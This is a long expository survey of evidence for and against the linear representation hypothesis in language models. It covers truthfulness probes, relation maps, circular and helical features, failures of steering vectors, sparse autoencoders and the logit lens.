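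There is evidence from both linear probing and steering for a truthfulness direction. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and others in which both methods worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model, for truthfulness and several other behaviours. It is less clear that the direction represents truth.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They then trained a logistic regression to tell factual from non-factual answers using the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. With no prior conversation, the resulting direction cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to held-out questions.

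Next, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and added two examples of reversed answers. In the readings, false answers now looked more factual than true ones. The regression had perhaps found something like "the answer expected here", which is normally the true one. To find a direction that didn't depend on the game, they retrained the regression with opposite-day examples included, labelled by whether the answers were actually true.

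They tested the new direction by replaying conversations produced by other models. In one, an AI discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The direction still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but its readings reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, which were more explicitly fictional, had much less effect.

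The model's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general questions, but from 78% to zero on questions about chakras. Smaller Gemma models changed less, and the 4-billion-parameter model's representations hardly changed.

The direction still sorted general facts correctly at the same point in the same conversation, so its meaning had not reversed. Instead, the model had changed where it placed particular statements along it. "What this speaker would assert" may be a better name for the feature than "truth". This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a probe as a lie detector, but less of a problem for the LRH, which requires features to have directions, whether or not researchers have named them correctly.

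Some of the steering results are harder to explain this way. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects on the model's behaviour at different points in a conversation. However, they intervened before the model gave its answer, whereas the probes read activations at the answer itself. The steering experiments therefore don't directly test the directions the probes found.

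### From a subject to its object

The fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet links a musician to an instrument. A constant offset from musicians to instruments would fail to capture such links because all trumpeters would need the same vector. An offset from cities to states would fail for the same reason.

A linear map is more flexible. If s is the activation for the subject at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object, the map is

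o ≈ Ws + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. W can shrink the differences between trumpeters to almost nothing, so that they all lead to "trumpet" while remaining distinct in other ways.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, used a method by Hernandez and colleagues to find such maps. In "Miles Davis plays the", s comes from the musician's name and o from the end of the phrase. Let F be everything the model computes between them. The method measures how each coordinate of o responds to a small change in each coordinate of s, and these responses form the matrix W. Near a particular subject sᵢ,

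F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + W(s − sᵢ)

The researchers averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation and then scaled W to improve the fit. Almost any smooth function is approximately linear close to a single point, but surprisingly, for some relations a map made from eight subjects also works for nearly all the others.

One test of a linear map checks whether it predicts the same word as the full model. A second test uses the map to edit the subject's activation, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Because the second test intervenes on the model, it gives some evidence that the model uses the information. Linear maps work much better for some relations than for others. In the original study by Hernandez and colleagues, a linear map worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations.

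Merullo and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the training data. They counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations occurred in about two trillion tokens of text, and compared the counts with the quality of the maps in OLMo models at eight stages of training. The success of the edits correlated more strongly with how often subjects and objects occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59). In OLMo-7B, edits worked more than 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in the training data. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. When a model reached the threshold during training didn't seem to matter, and some relations had good maps below it.

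In word2vec, by contrast, analogies still worked after co-occurrences between pairs such as "king" and "queen" were deleted. Many other words carry information about royalty and gender, but there may be few clues to which instrument a musician plays outside text that mentions both the musician and the instrument.

The frequency result is a correlation, and models also tend to recall frequent facts more accurately. But accurate recall isn't enough to produce a good map. Hernandez and colleagues found poor maps for companies and their chief executives even though the models had learned those facts well, as Lee and colleagues point out. Training models on text with deliberately altered frequencies would better test whether frequency is the cause.

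Relation maps also connect inner activations to the vocabulary. If u is the unembedding vector of "trumpet", and we ignore the final normalisation, the word's score is

u · (Ws + b) = (Wᵀu) · s + u · b

Wᵀu is a direction at the middle layer that indicates whether a musician plays the trumpet. It depends on the unembedding vector but generally points in another direction, and a different relation would give the same word a different direction. This fits the weak LRH but conflicts with the idea that each word has one direction with the same meaning at every layer.

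### Days on a circle

The best-known counterexample to the strong LRH comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, in which Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week form a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and we read them along the direction that points to Monday. Each reading is the cosine of the angle between that day and Monday:

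| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

This direction separates Monday from the other days but gives Tuesday and Sunday the same reading. Tilting it by 10 degrees towards Tuesday breaks the ties, but no single direction preserves the order of the week. Along the tilted direction, the days run Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

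Two directions at right angles are enough to represent the circle, because they give both coordinates of each point. The circle is therefore a counterexample to "one feature, one direction", but it still lies in a linear subspace, and Engels and colleagues call it linear in that sense.

A two-dimensional feature is a counterexample only if it can't be split into separate one-dimensional features. A place on a map has two coordinates, but latitude and longitude could be separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or are never active together. A circle isn't reducible because its coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0.

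#### Changing the day

To test whether models use the circle, the researchers asked them 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly despite having both circles, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task.

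They then replaced the day token's coordinates in the circle's plane with those of another day, and set the rest of that token's activation to its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

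This is good evidence that the later layers read the day from the circle, but it doesn't show that the model adds two days by rotating the point two-sevenths of a turn. In a 2026 study, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues argue that Llama answers such questions with ordinary base-10 addition instead.

#### A ring or seven spokes?

Researchers also disagree about whether the circle represents times between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggests that the circle might represent time continuously.

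Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt this interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a late-versus-early direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. So time of day seems to have a direction, but it is nearly at right angles to the weekdays.

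They also moved the activation around the ring at layer 2 in equal steps. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, as if the model were switching among seven states. When prompts expressed uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the direction of one day instead of moving to a point between the two. It also moved inwards, and its radius was 21–27% smaller when the two days were equally likely.

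If this is right, the weekdays are closer to the strong LRH than the circle suggests. Each day has its own direction, and the distance along it reflects how strongly the model represents that day. But the seven directions lie in one plane and overlap too much to combine freely. On an evenly spaced circle, adding the Monday and Wednesday vectors gives a vector that points in Tuesday's direction.

Gupta and colleagues discuss some weaknesses in the evidence. The scores of the weekday tokens account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern, and slow change in the output may not reliably mark the states a model normally occupies. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous properties such as colour.

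### Numbers, line lengths and onions

Numbers combine a line with a circle. Lee and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition on a helix. To see how this could work, imagine a helix that makes one turn every ten numbers and puts the number n at

(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

On the helix, 7 and 17 have the same angle, which gives their last digit, but different heights. A linear probe can read a number's size from its height but would miss the circular part. The helix is a counterexample to the strong LRH only if we treat the whole number as one feature, because size by itself would still have a direction.

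*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Some text has line breaks at a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To predict the next line break, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute these quantities.

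A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters on the current line (R² = 0.985), but the model's representation of that count was not confined to a single direction. When the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

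It would have been hard to detect the curve from accuracy alone. An R² of 0.985 over this range means a typical error of roughly four or five characters, about the same as the error of five from a more flexible set of 150 probes, one for each count. A linear probe can therefore score highly even when the representation is strongly curved, which is a good reason to be careful with the results for places and dates.

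The model also uses the curve. Removing the leading dimensions of the counting subspace at an early layer substantially worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In another experiment, the researchers changed where the model broke the line by replacing the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count.

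Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own orthogonal direction would take too many dimensions, while putting them all on a straight line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart. A curve that winds through six dimensions can keep neighbours further apart without very long vectors, but it also makes a count's vector more similar to those of some distant counts than to those of counts in between.

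Some attention heads use this geometry by rotating the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with an offset, with the curve for the line width. This gives a large inner product when the line is nearly full. The model then represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so that a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The final decision is therefore linear even though the counts are on a curve. None of these features needs its own word, since a count of 42 characters affects the prediction without the model having to write "42".

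Lee and colleagues cite a more radical counterexample from Csordás and others, who found that gated recurrent units (GRUs) encode a token's position in a sequence in concentric layers, like an onion. If a vector's length carries part of its meaning in this way, the code doesn't fit even Olah's broader definition of linearity. The result shows that neural networks can learn such a code, but it doesn't show that transformers do, because GRUs are recurrent networks.

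### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering is often presented as evidence that behaviours have directions, and it usually works on average. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined how often it works on individual questions, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about a behaviour such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

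For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions and subtracted the layer-13 activation for the answer that didn't show the behaviour from the activation for the answer that did. Braun averaged these differences to get a steering vector, then added it on 500 new questions to raise the score of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer. The vector lowered that relative score for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

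Behaviours tended to be easier to steer when the individual activation differences pointed more closely in the direction of their average, and when that average better separated the activations for the two kinds of answer. Both properties were associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

Vectors that point different ways partly cancel when averaged, so comparing the lengths of the individual differences with the length of their average, the steering vector, shows how much their directions vary. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, ratios of 2 and 4 would mean average cosines of 0.5 and 0.25 with the steering vector, or angles of about 60 and 76 degrees. So even for the easiest behaviours,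 most of the difference between two answers lies outside the steering direction.

Braun also built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no type of prompt was clearly better than the rest. Since quite different vectors can push the model towards the same answer, it is risky to call any one of them "the direction" for a behaviour.

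Braun concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple for many behaviours, whose representations are probably non-linear. The method may instead be unreliable because some of the datasets mix several behaviours, each with its own direction. An earlier study by Tan and others traced part of the unreliability to models' bias toward particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

In Braun's data, a linear classifier could still separate the answers when steering failed, but this is weak evidence about how the model represents the behaviours. The classifier was tested on the same 1,000 activations it was trained on, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points under almost any labels.

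*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts the prompts where steering failed into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the task, the original activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, though a vector too short to overcome the opposing activation might fail in the same way. In another 10–27% of failures, the later computation was very sensitive to small changes. Steering had almost no useful effect there, perhaps because small changes tend to have unpredictable results. Both types of failure show that a good direction isn't enough to control a model, but neither rules out a linear feature.

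### Why the middle layers look most linear

The proofs about linear representations cover only the final layer, but in the experiments that Lee and colleagues survey, the evidence for these representations is mostly strongest in the middle layers. Probing and steering for sentiment and political perspective tend to work best there. Several of the non-linear representations, including the number helix, come from the final layer.

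Part of the answer may be that the proofs concern properties of the next word, such as whether it will be "king" or "queen", while experiments often test for properties of the text so far, such as whether a review is favourable. The final activation only has to predict the next word, so if that word is "the", the model may no longer need to represent the reviewer's opinion there.

Linear structure should become clearer after the first layers, because a feature that depends on context can't be present until the model has computed it. In Gemma 3 27B, factuality became readable about a third of the way through the network, and the effects of the conversations then stayed fairly constant through the later layers. OthelloGPT's probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy in the middle of the network and were still at 99.5% at the end. For these features, accuracy levels off and stays high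 through the later layers.

Steering may become less effective in later layers for reasons unrelated to linearity. In the weekday task, Engels and colleagues found that the models copied the day to the final token at around layers 15 to 17, so changing the original day token after that had much less effect. A vector added near the end of the network also has few layers left to act on it.

In the weekday experiments, Gupta and colleagues got a smooth change in output when they moved the activation around the ring at layer 28, but abrupt steps at layer 2. Near the output, a change in the activation turns fairly directly into a change in the words' scores. The remaining layers can amplify or suppress a change made earlier. A smooth response at layer 28 is therefore better evidence of how the model scores words than of how it represents the days.

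These explanations account for some of the decline, but not for why so many of the curved representations appear in the last layer. A useful experiment would track one feature, such as whether the next word will be masculine or feminine, through every layer at the position where the model predicts that word. This would compare the layers while keeping the feature and token fixed.

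## What do sparse autoencoders add to the evidence?

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose a feature and then looked for its direction. This approach can't reveal features that nobody thought of, and a badly chosen label can make a linear feature look non-linear, as "black" and "white" did in OthelloGPT. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, each from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each direction responds to.

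### Superposition

Many neurons have no single meaning, so examining neurons one at a time is not a reliable way to find features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than a space has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. If there are more features than neurons, some features have to share neurons.

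The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that neurons that respond to several unrelated features don't prove superposition, because they can also appear when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A small example shows how superposition works. Suppose we store three features in two dimensions, using directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

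The activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, we take the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction and replace any negative result with zero.

| Active features | Activation | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are correct when one feature is active, half the correct size when two are active, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains.

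### How an SAE works

An SAE tries to recover directions like d₁, d₂ and d₃ from the activations alone. For an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix, b is a vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z is the sparse code, which is mostly zeros and has one number for each latent (dictionary entry). The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each column of D by the activation of its latent, then adds the results and a constant vector c to get the reconstruction ĥ.

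Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total activation of the latents. A larger λ gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

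The penalty also shrinks the values of active features. If only the first feature in our example is active, the loss is (1 − z₁)² + λz₁. With λ = 0.2, the loss is smallest at z₁ = 0.9, although the true value is 1. Some newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest entries of the code.

Each latent has a reading direction, its row of E, which works like a linear probe, and a writing direction, its column of D, which works like a steering vector. Garg and colleagues explain why the two may differ. Suppose "cat" has the writing direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). If we also read "cat" with (1, 0), a purely "happy" activation gives a "cat" reading of 0.6. The reading direction (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". So a feature's reading direction should be nearly orthogonal to other features' writing directions, but it needn't match the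 feature's own writing direction. Anyone comparing a latent with a token vector therefore has to choose which of the latent's directions to use.

### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues also calculated how many features a layer can store. Suppose a layer has d dimensions and there are m possible features. At most k features are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1, and we want to read every feature to within an error of ε.

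Their construction gives each feature a random direction of length 1. The inner product of the activation with one of these directions is the feature's true value plus interference from the other active features. If no two directions have an inner product larger than ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Random directions satisfy this condition with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

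For example, let m be a million, k be 4, and ε and δ both be 0.5. The features then fit in about 3,600 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A billion features would need only about 5,400 dimensions, because d grows with the logarithm of m. But with a million features, doubling the active features to eight would quadruple the requirement to about 14,500.

Garg and colleagues prove that no other choice of reading and writing directions can do much better. With linear reading, d has to grow almost as fast as k², but with non-linear reading it only has to grow about as fast as k. In our example with three features, linear reading gave 0.5 and 0.5 when the first two features were active. Searching for the non-negative code with the smallest sum that rebuilds the activation exactly gives the right answer, 1 and 1, but a layer can't do such a search in a single step. Adding a bias and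 an activation function to a linear probe, as an SAE's encoder does, hardly increases the capacity.

These are worst-case results, and real SAEs operate far outside the guarantee. One recent SAE has 65,536 latents, about 128 of them active at once, for a model with 4,096 dimensions. To guarantee an error below 0.5 with 128 active features, the random construction would need about three million dimensions. But the worst case occurs only when all the interference has the same sign. With random directions, most of the interference cancels, leaving a typical error of about √(128/4,096), or 0.18. Features that tend to occur together could interfere more.

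### From base64 to the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to decompose 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, by Anthropic's count, many of them interpretable. One feature responded to Arabic script and another to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Artificially activating either feature made the model produce the corresponding kind of text.

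The following year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The study's best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation makes the model write about the bridge. Lee and colleagues list other latents from the study, including ones for security vulnerabilities, sycophancy and code that implements addition. According to labindex's short summary of the study, also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the latents include concepts that apply across languages and to images as well as text.

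The steering results are good evidence for the weak LRH. The Golden Gate Bridge latent also doesn't fit the vocabulary-direction account well, since it represents a name of several words. But Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of latents, and we can't judge the rest from a few striking ones.

### How many latents track meaning?

The best measurement of this comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained an SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, and drew 1,000 latents at random. For each latent, they collected ten passages from different documents that activated it strongly. A latent passed if at least six passages shared a concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation mark, could explain them.

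Only 17.2% passed. The other 82.8% aren't necessarily token detectors, because the total includes latents with no clear pattern at all.

The answer also depends on how we define a meaningful latent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) classifies a latent as semantic based partly on whether the ten tokens it most strongly promotes in the output have similar embeddings and similar spellings, like "http", "HTTP" and "https". A latent that simply responded to those strings would probably fail Wang and colleagues' rule. Shares of meaningful latents aren't comparable between studies with such different definitions.

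*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that is most active on "living room" in English and doesn't respond to the French. The latent may represent token identity more than meaning. Neither study measures how many latents work across languages, so we don't know whether this one is more typical than the multilingual latents in Claude.

#### Reasoning or the word "wait"?

Several groups have used SAEs and reported finding latents for reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such latents in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activate each latent most strongly, such as "wait", into ordinary text.

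This raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main results, 23–66% of the latents showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining latents. Gemini wrote text that activated the latents but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning traces so that the latents barely activated. By the study's criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature.

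This test is demanding, since the search could run for ten rounds and stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind. A latent could fail it and still activate correctly on most ordinary text. It would help to know how an uncontroversial latent, such as the one for Arabic script, would do on the same test. But the token insertions alone show that a large difference in a latent's activation between two sets of texts is poor evidence that the latent represents reasoning.

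Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours simple cues. Suppose a reasoning trace has a cue such as "wait", which always lies along one direction with strength 1. The rest of the reasoning varies from trace to trace and also has a total strength of 1, but this is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the directions are orthogonal, a sparsity penalty with weight λ shrinks each coordinate by λ/2, or to zero if the coordinate is smaller than that. With λ = 0.4, the cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length, while the rest of the reasoning keeps at most about 5%.

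This simplified model takes the dictionary as given, but it explains how an SAE could lose most of the information about reasoning even if the transformer represented that information linearly.

#### Training on longer passages

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the emphasis on individual tokens by averaging activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before training the SAE. The share of latents that passed their test for meaning rose from 17.2% to 34.8%.

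They also tested whether latents could detect backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan and tries another. When they removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, the passage-level SAE's best latent still detected 66% of cases, while the token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. But with the cue words present, a token-level SAE had the best overall detection rate for reasoning.

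So the low share of meaningful latents depends partly on how researchers train SAEs. The passage-level result shows that a linear readout of Qwen's activations can detect backtracking even when the usual words are absent. But averaging can combine weak clues from many tokens, so there may be no clear backtracking direction at any single position.

### Latents from random transformers

To describe thousands of latents, researchers usually have a language model explain each one. They then score each explanation by how well it predicts where the latent is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a high score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned.

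Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between trained and random was larger for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

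One possible reason for the control result is that a token always has the same embedding, so even a random network will usually give it a recognisable activation. An SAE can then learn a latent for that token, and an explanation such as "the word *boat*" is easy to write and check. Such a latent supports only the identity claim.

A random linear map also preserves superposition. If an activation is Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying it by a matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z but a new dictionary, WD. Feed-forward layers aren't linear, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random ones if anything made their inputs look more like superposition, even when the inputs were GloVe word vectors.

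In the trained models, each latent activated on more kinds of token at later layers, while latents in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Ma and colleagues found a slightly different pattern in Gemma 3 4B, where latents were least concentrated on particular tokens in the middle layers and became more concentrated again near the output.

Heap and colleagues object to using average explanation scores as evidence of learned computation. They don't conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features, and they cite an experiment by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

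### Latents that are active much of the time

Many SAEs contain dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that these latents represent something real and are not a fault in training, although they are hard to explain from examples and seem to defeat the purpose of a sparse code.

In one experiment, researchers took activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the part that lay along the dense latents' directions, and trained a new SAE on what was left. Very few dense latents appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. The dense latents must therefore reflect something in the removed part of the activations. Many dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents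 to represent both ends of a scale.

Sun and colleagues found that one group of these latents promotes or suppresses output tokens that start with a particular letter. For the *R* latent, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with *r*. These latents resemble the first-letter directions in GPT-J's token embeddings, but they were found near the output rather than the input.

Another group, about 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, had reading directions that lay substantially in a part of the space that barely affects the tokens' scores directly. Some of these latents still changed how certain the model was of its prediction. Removing one pair made the model more confident, but the effect shrank when the RMSNorm scaling was held fixed. A likely mechanism is that a long vector in these directions makes RMSNorm shrink everything else, which brings the tokens' scores closer together. If so,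 these directions have a clear function that can't be inferred from the words they promote.

Some latents seem to change meaning from one text to another. A pair of opposite latents at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs, the model's continuations moved towards whichever concept the latent had matched in that text. A language model classified each continuation by which of the two concepts it fitted better. For the most effective pairs, the classification was uncertain for 2–5% of continuations when the examples came from the same text, but for 53–80% when they came from other texts.

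Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these latents might instead represent something general that is hard to describe. But if their meanings do depend on context, a direction can have a consistent effect on the model without a fixed meaning. That would be a problem for the constancy claim and for anyone who gives a latent a permanent label.

### How much depends on the SAE?

If an SAE found a model's real features, its results shouldn't depend much on choices such as dictionary size. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, however, a single base64 latent in a small dictionary split into three in a larger one. The researchers could still interpret all three, so splitting may provide more detail. Barez and colleagues use the example of a latent that responds to "bank". Splitting it into one latent for investment banks and another for river banks would be better than splitting it into several that just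 respond to the word.

Absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose one latent represents words that start with *s* and another represents the word "short". The SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding part of the "starts with *s*" direction to the "short" latent. Then only the "short" latent is active when the model reads "short", and the "starts with *s*" latent has a gap that isn't apparent from its label. Researchers can find such gaps by comparing the latent with a linear probe for the same property, but they need to know which property to test.

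Retraining an SAE with a different random seed can also produce a substantially different dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same. Common and semantically clear latents tend to be stable, as do broader groups of related latents. In poorly tuned SAEs, 10–50% of latents may also be dead, meaning they are almost never active.

SAE reconstructions are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues' passage-level SAE accounted for 93.8% of the variance in the averaged activations, and the remaining 6.2% could still matter, especially if errors build up over several layers. Barez and colleagues describe a test of cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reconstruct the outputs of feed-forward layers. When researchers replaced all the feed-forward outputs in an 18-layer model with reconstructions, the most likely next token stayed the same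 for only about 50% of prompts.

#### SAEs and simpler methods

If we already know which feature we want, training a linear probe is usually more direct. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested single latents as classifiers, choosing the best of 128 candidates for each dataset. Some of the chosen latents made sense, such as one for references to women on a task about the sex of historical figures. Others seemed unrelated to their task, and some had incorrect automatic descriptions.

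The paper acknowledges that ordinary classifiers might have led to the same findings. It argues that SAEs still have a practical advantage, because tools for describing their latents already exist. SAEs can also break a classification into several features, whereas a probe gives a single direction. These are good reasons to use SAEs for exploration, but they don't show that the latents are the features the model uses.

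Steering with latents can work too, although AxBench, a 2025 benchmark cited by Wang and colleagues, found that even simple baselines did better than SAEs. In Ma and colleagues' small experiment, amplifying one supposed reasoning latent reduced accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. But they added the latent's direction at twice its highest observed activation, so the drop may only show that adding a large enough vector damages the model.

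### Why an SAE cannot confirm the LRH

An SAE's decoder reconstructs every activation as a linear combination of features, whatever the activation's original structure, so Lee and colleagues classify much SAE research as assuming the LRH instead of testing it. Even a curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays, might not cause an obvious failure, because an SAE could reconstruct the circle quite well using a separate latent for each day.

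The sparsity assumption can also produce latents that don't correspond to the model's features. In the example with three features, the activation when the first two are active is (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. The correct dictionary reconstructs it exactly with two latents at 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If we add a fourth latent that points along (0.5, 0.87), the SAE can reconstruct it with one latent at 1, and the penalty falls to λ. If the two features occur together often enough, training will favour this extra latent, which would be perfectly interpretable as "both features at once" even though the data contain only three features.

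A poor reconstruction would also be hard to interpret, because the model's features might be non-linear or too dense, or the dictionary might be too small or badly trained.

An SAE is more useful as a source of candidate directions to test by other means. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's behaviour, whether activating it produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. A latent that passed these tests would support the weak LRH for that feature, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent does to some extent. It would provide little evidence about the strong form, because the SAE may have missed features that aren't linear.

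Barez and colleagues also describe work that instead fine-tunes the model so that its activations are sparse combinations of an SAE's directions. This could make the model easier to understand, but its features would be linear because the researchers trained the model to make them linear.

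## Can a direction inside the model be tied to each word in the vocabulary?

Researchers using an SAE find directions first and then look for names for them, whereas those using methods called lenses start with each token in the vocabulary and look for a corresponding direction at an inner layer. Such a direction would both belong to a word, as the vocabulary-direction account requires, and be a feature in the activations, as the LRH requires. Researchers can therefore use lenses to test both accounts on the same vectors.

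### The logit lens

A transformer normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer. In 2020, a blogger called nostalgebraist tried applying it earlier, a method now known as the logit lens. For an activation h at an inner layer,

scores = W norm(h)

where W is the output matrix. The scores rank all the tokens by how strongly the model would predict them if the remaining layers added nothing.

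*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives an example from layers 15 to 30 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers, the lens gave words like "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The model seems to identify the animal before the number of legs, although "spider" isn't in the prompt.

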